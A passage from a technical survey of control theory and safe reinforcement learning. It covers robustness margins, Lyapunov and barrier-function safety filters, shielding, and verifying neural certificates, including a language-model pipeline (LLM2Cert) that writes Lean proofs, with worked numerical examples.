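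The calculation now works backwards from the second action. Raising that action by a small amount would increase the cost at a rate of 2 × 14.4 = 28.8. Raising the first action would change both later leans, so its rate is 2 × 12 + 1.2 × 28.8 = 58.6. Both actions should therefore be negative. Lowering each one by a tenth of its rate gives actions of −5.9 and −2.9, and the cost drops to 201. Repeating this brings the actions to the optimum. Machine-learning researchers train neural networks with the same backward calculation, called backpropagation.

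Recht makes a similar claim about training a robot on many simulated versions of itself, each with different masses or friction. He says the goal is to perform well on average over the unknown parameters, which control theorists have studied as dual control since the 1960s. The comparison is only partly right, because in Feldbaum's theory of dual control the controller also probes the system to find out which version it is controlling. A policy without memory can't do that, however many versions it trains on.

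Researchers can also arrive at the same mathematics without being in contact. One example is *optimism in the face of uncertainty*, an exploration rule in which the learner acts as if each uncertain option were as good as the data plausibly allow. It then either benefits from its choice or learns that the option is bad. Vernade and colleagues write that researchers in control and in statistics discovered the idea independently, and cite papers from 1982 and 1985.

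### How rigorous control theory is

The contrast between proofs and benchmarks also depends on the proofs guaranteeing as much as they seem to. In *At least it's an ethos?*, Recht argues that optimal control gives "a false sense of interpretability and rigor". Most problems of realistic size can't be solved exactly, so engineers solve an approximation and can't be sure that its solution works for the original problem. If the measurements are uncertain, the problem is at best PSPACE-complete, meaning that no efficient algorithm for it is known, and at worst undecidable. The linear-quadratic regulator is the one case that engineers can really solve, and even it isn't reliably robust.

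John Doyle showed how fragile in 1978, in a paper on guaranteed margins whose whole abstract was "There are none." A version of the example uses the plant

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u,

with cost accumulating at the rate 60(x₁ + x₂)² + u². If the controller can measure both variables, the optimal action is u = −10(x₁ + x₂). The plant then stays stable as long as the actuator has more than a fifth of its assumed strength, with no upper limit.

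Suppose instead that the sensor measures only x₁, with some noise, and that random disturbances push both variables equally. The optimal design keeps the same gain and adds a *Kalman filter*, which estimates the state from the measurements. If the disturbances are 60 times as intense as the sensor noise, the filter's gain is also 10. The loop is then stable only if the actuator's strength, relative to the assumed value, is below

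1 + 1/(10 × 10) = 1.01.

The plant becomes unstable if the actuator is just over 1 per cent too strong or about 7 per cent too weak. Heavier weights on the state and stronger disturbances raise both gains and shrink the margin towards zero.

Recht concludes that real robustness comes more from engineering expertise, with years of simulation and pilot programmes, than from mathematical rigour. This is a fair criticism of optimal control, which reinforcement learning inherited, but it applies less directly to the rest of control theory. Vernade and colleagues cite the same paper to explain why control engineers came to treat optimality as secondary to stability. A similar problem emerged in adaptive control a few years later, when Rohrs and colleagues showed that designs with proofs could become unstable on realistic plants. In both cases control theorists found the flaw themselves, and others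 in the field then worked on methods that tolerate larger errors.

Robust control is difficult, and Recht says that people hate it because it produces conservative policies. Recht still recommends learning some of it, even to people whose systems are too nonlinear for the theory to cover. If a robustness problem appears in a simple linear example, they shouldn't just hope that it won't appear in a harder nonlinear one.

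## Reinforcement learning with stability proofs and safety filters

Some researchers combined the two traditions. Most of them left the learning algorithm unchanged and restricted its actions, so that a proof of stability or safety holds whatever the algorithm has learned.

### A menu of safe controllers

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, had a learning agent choose among a few controllers instead of raw motor commands. The designer picks the controllers so that each one lowers a known Lyapunov function L by at least a fixed amount per step until the system reaches its target. If L starts at 10 and falls by at least 0.5 a step, the system arrives within 20 steps. The proof holds however the agent chooses among the controllers, even when it explores at random.

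They tested the idea on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up and balance. Its motor had less than a quarter of the torque needed to hold it horizontal, so the pendulum had to swing back and forth to gain energy. If θ is the angle from upright and ω the angular speed, the energy is 1 + cos θ + ω²/2, which is 0 when the pendulum hangs at rest and 2 when it balances. A torque u changes the energy at the rate uω, so pushing in the direction of motion adds energy. The Lyapunov function is 2 minus the energy. Once the energy reaches 2, the motor switches off and the pendulum coasts to the top.

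The safest agent chose once a second between full and half torque, both in the direction of motion. Other agents could also apply a constant torque in one direction, which doesn't guarantee progress. The last agent in the table also had no coasting rule.

| Menu | First ten tests that succeeded | Mean time, first ten training runs | Mean time, final tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-raising controllers only | 100% | 25 s | 21.0 s |
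| Those and steady pushes | 96% | 36 s | 19.8 s |
| Steady pushes only | 82% | 62 s | 19.5 s |
| Steady pushes and a linear-quadratic regulator | 50% | 317 s | 18.7 s |

The restricted agent performed much better at first and slightly worse in the end. The fastest way to swing the pendulum up includes pushing against its motion near each turning point. This turns the pendulum round sooner but briefly lowers its energy, which the menu doesn't allow. Perkins and Barto accept the slightly worse final performance, and acknowledge that an engineer still has to worry whether the real system behaves like the model.

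### Growing a region of attraction

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, started from a rough model and learned its errors. They used a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that gives a prediction and a margin of error for every state and action. The margin is narrow near past measurements and wide elsewhere. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, had already used this method to find the region of attraction of a fixed controller. The 2017 algorithm improves the controller as well:

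1. At each point on a grid of states, check that the Lyapunov function falls even for the worst next state within the margin of error. It must fall by a little extra, to cover the gaps between grid points.
2. Find the largest contour of the Lyapunov function inside which every grid point passes. The region inside it is the estimated region of attraction.
3. Among the actions that are sure to keep the system in this region, try the one with the widest margin of error and record what happens.
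4. Update the Gaussian process, improve the controller and return to step 1.

In the broom example, the optimal controller shrinks a lean of x to 0.406x at each step. Suppose the model may be wrong by up to 0.2x². The lean is then sure to shrink only if 0.406|x| + 0.2x² is less than |x|, which holds for leans below 2.97. If measurements inside that range halve the possible error, the range doubles to 5.94. The learner can therefore show that a lean of 5 is recoverable before the broom has ever leaned that far.

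The proof assumes that the dynamics have no sudden jumps and that the margins of error contain the true dynamics with a chosen probability. The designer must also supply a Lyapunov function and an initial controller that works close to the target. With the chosen probability, the estimated region then always lies inside the true one.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the algorithm on keeping a simulated pendulum upright. Their initial model gave the pendulum too little mass and no friction, so the first controller pushed too weakly and worked only for small leans. After 50 measurements, a neural network controlled the pendulum much better and from a larger region, and the pendulum never fell during learning. However, they used narrower error margins than the theorem requires, so the guarantee holds for each state separately, not for all states at once. The grid also limits the method to small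 systems.

### A Lyapunov function for expected cost

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used the word "Lyapunov" for something else. They wanted to keep an agent within a limit d on its total expected cost, as in a constrained Markov decision process. If c(x) is the cost of visiting state x, their function L is never negative, is zero when the episode ends, is at most d at the start, and satisfies

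L(x) ≥ c(x) + expected L at the next state.

L works like a remaining budget. Each state's cost comes out of it, so the total expected cost cannot exceed its starting value.

To construct L, the algorithm needs a baseline policy that already stays within the limit. Suppose the limit is 5, the baseline has an expected cost of 1, and an episode lasts 40 steps on average. The unused 4 units allow an extra 0.1 per step. At each state, the new policy may differ from the baseline if the change raises the expected future cost, measured with L, by no more than 0.1. Dynamic programming can handle these separate limits at each state, which replace the single limit on the whole episode. The new policy then becomes the baseline for the next round. If the algorithm knows the costs exactly, every policy it produces stays within the limit.

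This doesn't prove stability, because L measures the harm still to come, whereas an ordinary Lyapunov function is zero only at the target. L stays at zero for a car that accelerates forever along an empty road, even though the car's state grows without limit. The inequality also holds only on average, so an unlucky step can raise L. Like other limits on expected cost, the method therefore allows a rare crash.

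The test used a 25 by 25 grid in which each obstacle the agent crossed counted as 1 toward the safety limit. With a known map, the safe version of policy iteration always stayed within the limit and performed well. More conservative methods hardly improved on the baseline, while the Lagrangian method exceeded the limit as the obstacles became denser. Chow and colleagues also trained neural networks without a map, starting from random policies. Once training found a safe policy, all later policies stayed safe. That result is empirical, because a random starting policy may exceed the limit. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) addressed continuous actions, which the 2018 algorithms could not easily handle.

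### Barrier-function filters

A *safety filter* lets the agent propose any action and changes only dangerous ones. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into a monitor that measures danger, a fallback controller known to be safe, and a rule for when and how to intervene.

The simplest example is a plant that moves at whatever speed the controller sets, dx/dt = u, and must stay at or below a wall at x = 1. The barrier function is h = 1 − x, which changes at the rate −u. The barrier condition from the first section, with α(h) = αh for a fixed gain α, requires −u ≥ −α(1 − x), or

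u ≤ α(1 − x).

At x = 0.8 with a gain of 1, the largest permitted velocity is 0.2. If the policy proposes u = 2, the filter cuts it to 0.2, while a proposal of 0.1 or −3 passes unchanged. If the policy keeps proposing 2, the distance to the wall shrinks as 0.2e^(−t), so x approaches 1 without reaching it. With a gain of 10, the limit at x = 0.8 is 2, so the filter intervenes later and slows the plant more sharply. When there are several actions, the filter picks the permitted combination closest to the proposed one, usually by solving a small optimisation problem.

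A digital filter also has to update often enough. If it allows u = 2 at x = 0.8 and holds that speed for 0.15 seconds, x reaches 1.1. In this example, the gain times the update interval must not exceed 1.

### Predictive filters, reachability and shields

Most machines cannot change speed instantly. Suppose the controller sets a vehicle's acceleration u, between −1 and 1, and the vehicle's speed is v. The rate of change of 1 − x is now −v, which doesn't contain u, so the barrier condition no longer restricts the action. The vehicle needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so while it is moving towards the wall, it is safe only if x + v²/2 ≤ 1.

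A *predictive filter* can check this by simulating the proposed action for one step, followed by the fallback controller, here full braking. If the simulated vehicle stops in time, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the real vehicle brakes at once. With x = 0.5, v = 0.9 and steps of a tenth of a second, full acceleration would bring the vehicle to x = 0.595 at speed 1. It could then stop only at x = 1.095, so the filter blocks the action. Coasting for one step and then braking would stop it at x = 0.995, so the filter allows coasting. More elaborate versions use model predictive control to search for a safe sequence of actions instead of relying on one fixed fallback.

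*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the safe states in advance. It gives each state a safety value like the one that Rao and colleagues learn, the smallest margin ahead under worst-case disturbances. This value satisfies an equation much like Bellman's:

V(x) = the smaller of the margin at x and the best achievable V at the next state.

The controller can still avoid the wall exactly when V ≥ 0. In the vehicle example, V is 1 − x − v²/2 whenever the vehicle is moving towards the wall, which gives the same limit as before. A filter that uses V can allow every safe action, but computing V requires a grid over the state variables. With 100 values per variable, the vehicle needs 10,000 grid points and a quadrotor with ten state variables needs 10²⁰. Rao and colleagues add that a filter which acts only at the edge of the safe set intervenes erratically if the policy keeps choosing actions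 that lead out of the set.

*Shielding* applies the same reasoning to systems with finitely many states. The designer writes the rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements such as "the battery is never flat away from the charger". A program deletes every state that breaks a rule. It then deletes every state in which all available actions might lead to a deleted state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to delete. The shield then blocks any action that might lead to a deleted state. For example, a robot three steps from its charger with three steps of charge left may only head for the charger.

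*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) describes work in which a program automatically built shields from such rules. Agents with a shield learned better than those without one, but the program needed some prior information about the system to identify unsafe actions.

### When the model is wrong

All these calculations use a model. The table shows what happens when the real plant differs from the model dx/dt = u. In each case, the barrier filter has a gain of 1, the system starts at x = 0.8, and the policy keeps pushing towards the wall.

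| Real plant | Result |
|---|---|
| dx/dt = u, as modelled | x approaches 1 and never reaches it |
| dx/dt = 2u, an actuator twice as strong | The same, but faster |
| dx/dt = u + 0.1, a steady push | x crosses the wall after 1.1 seconds and settles at 1.1 |
| dx/dt = −u, a reversed actuator | A proposed u = −2 passes, and x hits the wall after 0.1 seconds |

The stronger actuator does no harm because the permitted speed still falls to zero at the wall. The steady push continues when u is zero, so the filter cannot stop the plant in time. With the reversed actuator, the filter is useless because it lets through exactly the actions that lead to the wall.

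If the designer knows that the push is at most 0.1, tightening the condition to u ≤ (1 − x) − 0.1 ensures that the plant never crosses the wall. But if there is no push, the filter still stops the plant at 0.9, so protecting against a possible error makes the last tenth of a unit unusable.

The predictive filter is also sensitive to errors in the fallback. If the vehicle's brakes are 20 per cent weaker than modelled, the vehicle hits the wall at a speed of 0.39 after the coasting step that the filter allowed.

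### Learning with the filter switched on

A filter can protect a machine during training, but it makes learning harder. At x = 0.8, the barrier filter turns proposals of 0.5, 2 and 20 into the same action, 0.2. Because all three lead to the same outcome, the critic's feedback to the actor doesn't show which was closest to being acceptable. Cao and colleagues also point out that abrupt switches to a fallback controller make the critic's estimates less reliable.

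Their method, AutoSafe, blends the two controllers instead of switching between them. The machine executes

(1 − λ) × learned action + λ × safe action,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the danger grows. The random variation that the agent uses for exploration shrinks at the same time. At λ = 0.5, for instance, its standard deviation is half as large. In simulation AutoSafe was about as safe as standard filters and performed as well as or better than other safe learning methods. Cao and colleagues also trained it on a physical pole on a cart. But they choose λ by a formula that only approximately limits the probability of an unsafe action, and the method needs a safe controller for every state.

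Yun and colleagues keep a strict filter and train the task policy through it. Their method begins with a small region around an equilibrium where a simple linear controller is provably safe. Reinforcement learning then trains a backup policy to bring the machine into that region quickly without breaking any limits. During operation, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state and allows only actions that leave the machine able to return safely to the region. This doesn't require a proof that the backup policy works everywhere. A poor backup policy gives the machine less room to move, because the filter can guarantee a return from fewer states. The task policy learns with the filter as its last layer. The filter is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a change in the proposed action would alter the executed one.

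In the harder of the two tests, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a vertical loop that rose half a metre above the height limit. Each method was trained ten times, and each resulting policy was flown 1,000 times.

| Method | Flights that respected the ceiling | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian method | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained policy optimization | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Large fixed penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
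| Ordinary barrier filter | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Predictive shield | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Backup filter, hand-designed backup | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Backup filter, learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m |

Methods that limit expected cost did badly here, and the strict filters differed mainly in how much performance they gave up. The fixed penalty did surprisingly well. Its flights never went more than 4 millimetres above the ceiling, and it tracked the loop better than every strict filter except the one with a learned backup. But it has no proof, and with a smaller penalty only 47.3 per cent of flights stayed below the ceiling.

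When Yun and colleagues added the filter only after training, every flight was still safe, but tracking was 41 to 45 per cent worse than when they trained with it. When they trained with the filter and then removed it, no flight was safe. This is unsurprising because the reference path crosses the ceiling, but it means the filter has to stay on after training.

The filter took 0.62 milliseconds per decision on a graphics processor, which is fast enough for flight. But the simulated quadrotor obeyed the same equations that the filter used, so the perfect scores confirm the theorem without showing what would happen if the model were wrong. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work.

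The physical cart-pole is therefore useful evidence, even though it is small and tolerates errors. Berkenkamp and colleagues cite their own earlier work on a quadrotor, in which a related algorithm safely tuned a controller's parameters. Those methods require resetting the machine between trials and produce a controller that suits only one task.

### Open problems in the 2025 review

Kushwaha and Biron find that the field has moved from model-based to model-free methods since 2017. Since 2022, the most active area has been work combining Lyapunov and barrier functions. They consider high-dimensional systems and incomplete measurements the main obstacles for all these methods.

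They also list problems specific to each type of method. Lyapunov methods can lose their guarantee when a neural network only approximates the Lyapunov function, or when the system meets conditions unlike those in training. Barrier filters can run out of permitted actions, or bring the machine to a permanent stop. For example, a robot whose target lies directly behind an obstacle may halt in front of the obstacle because every action that moves it towards the target also moves it towards the obstacle.

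Combining the Lyapunov and barrier functions doesn't remove the conflict between convergence and safety. For the plant dx/dt = u with a wall at x = 1 and a target at x = 2, decreasing the Lyapunov function (x − 2)² at the wall requires u to be positive, but the barrier requires u to be zero or negative. Designers usually relax the Lyapunov condition, which preserves safety but sacrifices the proof of convergence. Model errors make it harder to predict where such conflicts will occur.

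### Whether the filter needs too much knowledge

An engineer could object that if model-free learning needs a filter that uses a model, one might as well use the model to design the whole controller. Yun and colleagues accept the premise, writing that formal guarantees are generally impossible without prior knowledge of the dynamics.

One reply is to learn the model, as Berkenkamp and colleagues do. In the wall example, measurements that narrow the possible push from 0.1 to 0.01 would let the filter use almost all of the space. The designer then needs to know less in advance, but still has to know how quickly the dynamics can change between measured states and needs a working controller to start with.

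Others use no model and rely on the critic. *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues, 2024) accepts an update to the critic only if its estimate of the cost-to-go has fallen by at least a fixed amount ν since the last accepted update. If no such update exists, a known stabilising controller takes over for that step. Because the estimate cannot fall below zero, the number of accepted updates in a run is finite. With an initial estimate of 100 and ν = 0.5, there can be at most 199. After that only the stabilising controller acts, so the combination provably reaches the target too.

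In a simulation with 25 random seeds, a wheeled robot had to reach a target near a patch of ground that it was penalised for crossing. CALF always reached the target. It also learned to drive round the patch, which the stabilising controller alone did not take into account. The ordinary learning algorithm that CALF builds on never reached the target.

CALF calculates without a model, but it needs a controller that stabilises the plant from every starting state. An engineer usually has to know a lot about the plant to be sure that a controller does this. The theorem also covers only reaching the target, not avoiding collisions on the way. The safety value that Rao and colleagues learn addresses collisions and requires neither a model nor a stabilising controller, but its guarantee doesn't cover training.

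Critic-based proofs are also easy to get wrong. *A note on stabilizing reinforcement learning* (Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin, 2021) identified an error in an actor-critic design by Vamvoudakis and colleagues that several later papers had followed. The design adds a correction to the actor's output to compensate for neural network errors. With a single state variable, the correction is −Kx²/(A + x²), where K and A are positive constants. The proof assumed that the correction always lowers the Lyapunov function, but it pushes in the same direction whichever side of the target the state is on.

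The plant dx/dt = x + u from the adaptive dynamic programming example illustrates the problem. Its optimal controller, u = −2.414x, brings every state back to zero. With the correction added at K = 4 and A = 1, a state that starts at −1 moves away from zero and settles at −2.414. Osinenko, Yaremenko and Osokin gave their own counterexample and concluded that the design has no simple fix. The underlying difficulty is that nobody can know in advance how closely a given network will approximate the optimal policy.

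The objection is correct that every guarantee here depends on prior knowledge of the plant, whether as equations, error margins or a controller that already works. It is a less convincing reason to give up learning, because a filter requires only the knowledge relevant to safety. The quadrotor's filter used the equations of flight and the height of the ceiling, while the policy learned how to fly the loop. Engineers often know a machine's mechanics well but have no formula for its task. A filter makes good sense in those cases, though it helps much less with the office-cleaning robot.

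## Neural certificates

Many of the methods in the previous section need a Lyapunov or barrier function, which someone must first find. A *neural certificate* is a neural network that an engineer trains to be such a function and then checks. If the check shows that the network meets the required conditions at every state, the proof of stability or safety is as good as one that uses a function found by hand, regardless of how the training went.

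### From guesswork to training

Dawson, Gao and Fan explain in their survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022) that an engineer who designs a certificate by hand has to guess both the function's form and its coefficients. The theory of certificates is more than a century old, but general numerical methods for finding them emerged only in the decade before the survey.

For plants with polynomial equations, engineers can use *sum-of-squares programming*. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares is never negative. For example, x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1. A computer can search for a polynomial V such that both V and its rate of decrease have this form. The search takes much more computation as the number of state variables grows. For a polynomial of degree six, the computer has to find a matrix with 10 rows for two state variables and 1,771 rows for 20.

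Some stable plants also have no polynomial Lyapunov function that works for all states. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use one of them as a test:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂
dx₂/dt = −x₂.

This is a weaker argument for neural networks than it looks, because engineers usually need a certificate only on a bounded region. FOSSIL, an older tool whose network is a polynomial, certified the same plant on a square 20 units wide in 12 seconds.

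The better argument is that a neural network can represent almost any function, so the engineer doesn't have to guess the certificate's form. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao trained a Lyapunov function and a controller together, and used a solver to look for states where the Lyapunov conditions failed. By 2022 Dawson and colleagues could list applications to walking robots with uncertain parameters, quadrotors flying through propeller turbulence and decentralised control of more than 1,000 agents. They also point out that a certificate can guide training. The learning algorithm can use each violated condition to identify what is wrong with the controller, so a separate reward is optional.

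### The learner and the verifier

Training needs a loss function that is large when the Lyapunov conditions fail. A typical one is

loss = α₁V(0)² + α₂ · average of φ(−V(x)) + α₃ · average of φ(dV/dt).

The averages run over a sample of states, and the weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ are positive. The simplest choice for φ is φ(z) = max(0, z), which is zero where a condition holds and grows with the violation. Yarbrough and colleagues use a smoothed version that also slightly penalises states that barely satisfy the condition.

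A sample can't cover every state, so the training alternates with a check, in a loop called *counterexample-guided synthesis*:

1. The learner adjusts V to lower the loss on the sampled states.
2. The verifier searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition.
3. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the sample and trains again.
4. If it proves that there is none, V is a Lyapunov function on that region.

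Take the plant

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2x₂
dx₂/dt = −x₂

on the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1. Let V = a + wb, where a is the size of x₁, b is the size of x₂ and w is a weight to be learned. Four *ReLU* neurons, which output max(0, z), can represent this function. Suppose that training starts with w = 1 and the sample contains the states (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (−1, 1). V falls at rates of 1, 0.5 and 4 there, so the loss is already zero. But V isn't a Lyapunov function, as the middle column shows.

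| Signs of x₁ and x₂ | dV/dt when w = 1 | dV/dt when w = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | −a + b | −a − 0.5b |
| Opposite | −a − 3b | −a − 4.5b |

V rises wherever the signs agree and b is larger than a. The verifier returns the worst case, (0, 1), where V rises at a rate of 1. With that state in the sample, the loss is no longer zero, so training increases w. Once w reaches 2.5, V falls everywhere except at the target and the check succeeds.

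The check is easy here because V consists of four flat pieces, each with a constant slope. Hyperlyve applies the same idea to larger ReLU networks, which also divide the state space into pieces on which V is flat. V is positive throughout a piece if it is positive at the corners (other than the target). Within a piece, V's rate of change is the plant's equations multiplied by constants, so the network adds no complexity. The program finds all the pieces, many in parallel, and checks each one. It returned 15 counterexamples at once for one early candidate on a pendulum with a neural-network controller.

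### Low training loss

Without a verifier, an engineer knows only that the loss is low on the sampled states. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) measured how much assurance that gives. Their plants are subject to random disturbances, and each must reach a goal without entering an unsafe set. The certificate V is never negative, is at most 1 at every starting state and at least β at every unsafe state, and falls on average until the plant reaches the goal. The chance that V ever reaches β is then at most 1/β, so β = 20 guarantees at least a 95 per cent chance of success.

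They first trained networks in the usual way, penalizing violations at sampled states, and then tested them on a large fresh sample. In every case study, at least one state in the fresh sample violated a condition.

### Statistical bounds

Kong and colleagues then kept every layer of the network fixed except the last, and chose the last layer's weights so that the conditions held at all of N random states. Because V depends linearly on those weights, this is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. A theorem then limits the fraction ε of states that can still violate the conditions. With confidence 1 − δ and d weights in the last layer, it is enough to have

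N ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + d)/ε.

The number of state variables doesn't appear in the formula. With a million samples and a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹, the bound for one family of test plants was 0.013 per cent of states, whether the plants had two state variables or ten. Each run took about a minute and a half.

The two results are less alike than they seem because the same share of the volume is much wider in ten dimensions than in two. If the samples are spread evenly, 0.013 per cent of a square is a square with sides 1.1 per cent as long, while in ten dimensions it is a cube with sides 41 per cent as long. The plant could spend a lot of time in a patch that wide, and the 95 per cent guarantee holds only if the conditions are satisfied there too. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't rule out such a patch.

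Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, estimate how bad the worst state is instead of what share of states are bad. Their program starts many searches at random states, and each search moves noisily towards higher values of dV/dt. The program groups the searches into blocks and keeps the highest value from each block. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, describes how such maxima are distributed, so the program can estimate the highest value that any state could produce. If the upper confidence limit on that estimate is below zero, the program accepts V.

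The stated confidence can be as high as 99.99 per cent, but it assumes that the searches covered the region well. A narrow peak that every search missed would not affect the estimate. Zanotta and colleagues say that nobody can generally confirm good coverage from a finite number of searches, and call the result a conditional certificate.

### Complete checks

A complete check covers every state in the region. Verifiers do this in several ways.

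An *SMT solver* is a program that decides whether a set of formulas has a solution. The engineer uses it to search for a state that violates a condition. The solver either proves that no such state exists, which means the condition holds, or finds one, which gives the learner a counterexample. One widely used solver, dReal, can also report that a slightly loosened version of the problem has a solution, which leaves open whether the original condition holds.

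*Branch-and-bound* calculates a guaranteed bound on a function over a whole cell of states, and splits the cell if the bound is too loose to prove the claim. Suppose a verifier must show that x² − x stays below 0.3 for every x between 0 and 1. Over the whole interval, x² is at most 1 and x is at least 0, so the first upper bound is 1, which is too high. Splitting the interval in half gives bounds of 0.25 and 0.5. Splitting the upper half again gives 0.0625 and 0.25, which completes the proof with three cells. The true maximum is 0, so the splits were needed only because the bounds were loose.

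The limits are tighter if the network's output can't change quickly. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) build networks whose output can change by at most a chosen amount per unit of distance. If that amount is 1 and V is 0.3 at the centre of a square with sides of 0.4, then V is at least 0.017 everywhere in the square, because no point is more than 0.283 from the centre. They also derive limits on how fast the slope can change, which let the program verify larger cells. For a pole on a cart, their program took 13 seconds to verify that V decreases, while dReal had not finished after four hours.

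Kong and colleagues build the limits into the training. Their second method divides the region into cells, calculates the worst possible violation in each cell and uses the sum as the loss. A loss of zero is then a proof, so no separate verifier is needed. The method can also train the controller at the same time. In a 23-hour run, it did this for a simplified model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, with three state variables, moving from near-hover to forward flight.

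A *proof assistant* such as Lean checks a written proof line by line with a small, trusted program. It can handle exact statements that solvers can't, but someone has to write the proof.

### LLM2Cert

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave that job to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also proposes the certificates, which are short formulas rather than neural networks. Solvers check what they can, and the model tries to prove the rest in Lean.

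Their worked example has two state variables and two actions:

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₁
dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂.

The plant starts within 0.6 of the origin and must never come within 1 of the point (2, 2). Each action must stay between −1 and 1. The model's first proposal was the barrier function h = 1 − x₁² − x₂², with the controller u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²). This h is positive inside a circle of radius 1, so the proof needs four statements:

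1. The actions stay within their limits. This is true because x/(1 + x²) is never larger than a half in size.
2. h is not negative at any starting state. Its lowest value there is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64.
3. h is negative at every unsafe state. The nearest one is 1.83 from the origin.
4. h is increasing everywhere on the circle, so the plant can't cross it outwards.

Solvers proved the first three statements. The fourth contains a cosine, which two of the four solvers don't support. dReal needs finite limits on every variable, and the problem sets none. The last solver reached its 30-second time limit, so the statement went to Lean. The model's first two proofs failed on technical errors, and Lean's error messages helped it write a third, which Lean accepted.

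The proof itself is short. On the circle, h changes at the rate

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

Neither x₁² nor x₂² exceeds 1 there, so the first two terms are at least x₁² and x₂², which add up to 1. The third term is at least −0.7, because x₁x₂ is at most 1/2 in absolute value. The last term is never negative. So h increases at a rate of at least 0.3.

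An engineer could probably have avoided using Lean here. Both variables lie between −1 and 1 everywhere on the circle, and an engineer could have stated those limits and tried dReal instead. But LLM2Cert passes on each statement exactly as the problem defines it, without adding such limits.

The system certified 81 of 105 test plants. It certified 57 with only the solvers and 60 with only Lean. Cao and colleagues then reran each tool on the 81 successful certificates, allowing up to 15 minutes per statement.

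| | Proved, of 41 polynomial plants | Proved, of 40 other plants |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers alone | 41, in 1.7 seconds on average | 18, in 8 seconds |
| Lean alone | 30, in 8.5 minutes | 34, in 10.6 minutes |

Lean only slows verification for polynomial plants, but it proves nearly twice as many certificates as the solvers for plants with cosines and similar functions.

### Benchmarks fitted to the solvers

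Cao and colleagues built the set of 105 plants because they distrusted the existing tests. They collected 233 entries from 15 papers and an earlier benchmark. Removing duplicates, close variants and cases outside their scope left 80, including only seven of the 29 entries with five or more state variables. Most published test plants were small and polynomial, the kind solvers handle best. They therefore added 25 plants, most of them larger or with limits on the control.

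They also found that researchers had often changed the problem to suit the solver. Some left out a patch around the target, where V and its rate of change are both close to zero and rounding errors matter. Others replaced cosines with polynomial approximations, or counted dReal's inconclusive answer as a success. Cao and colleagues ran five earlier pipelines on the 51 plants that at least one of the five supports. The pipelines certified 19 by their own rules, but only 11 of those certificates passed the strict conditions. LLM2Cert certified 40 of the 51, though it missed two that the older pipelines had certified by their own rules.

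Of these changes, leaving out a tiny patch around the target does little harm if a separate analysis covers it. Hyperlyve still leaves out a box that extends 10⁻⁶ in each direction. Accepting an inconclusive answer is worse because there may be a real counterexample.

LLM2Cert certified 83 per cent of the published plants and 60 per cent of the added ones. The added plants are mostly harder, but the language model may also have seen certificates for some of the published ones during training. The 60 per cent is probably a better guide to how LLM2Cert would do on a new problem.

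### How structure helps with larger plants

Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking whether a ReLU network satisfies either Lyapunov condition, positivity or decrease, is co-NP-complete. If a program could do this in polynomial time for every network and plant, P would equal NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is a worst-case result, so fast checks may still be possible when the network or the plant has a helpful structure.

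*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) used such structure to certify plants with thousands of state variables. The table shows the largest test for each method, but it isn't a ranking because the plants differ.

| Method | State variables | Time | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, cells | 5 | 32 hours | The conditions hold at every state |
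| Wei and colleagues | 8 | 9.5 hours | They hold outside a small ball around the target, despite bounded disturbances |
| Yarbrough and colleagues | 10 | 77 seconds | They hold outside a tiny box around the target |
| Kong and colleagues, samples | 10 | 94 seconds | They hold except on at most 0.013% of states |
| Zanotta and colleagues | 500 | Under 10 minutes | They hold with 99.99% confidence, if the search was thorough |
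| Alavi and colleagues | 13,659 | 13 minutes | They hold at every state, if the plant is monotone |

Methods that divide the region into cells scale worst with the number of variables. On one family of plants, Kong and colleagues' method needed 607 cells with two variables, 7,319 with three, 61,228 with four and 342,208 with five. It still improved on the earlier method they compared it with, which ran out of memory with three variables.

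Hyperlyve's running time depends more on the number of flat pieces in V and the complexity of the plant's equations than on the number of state variables. Its ten-variable test was a model of an epidemic spreading through a network, for which V had only 107 pieces. A robot arm with four state variables and a neural-network controller took 53 minutes, about 40 times as long as the epidemic model.

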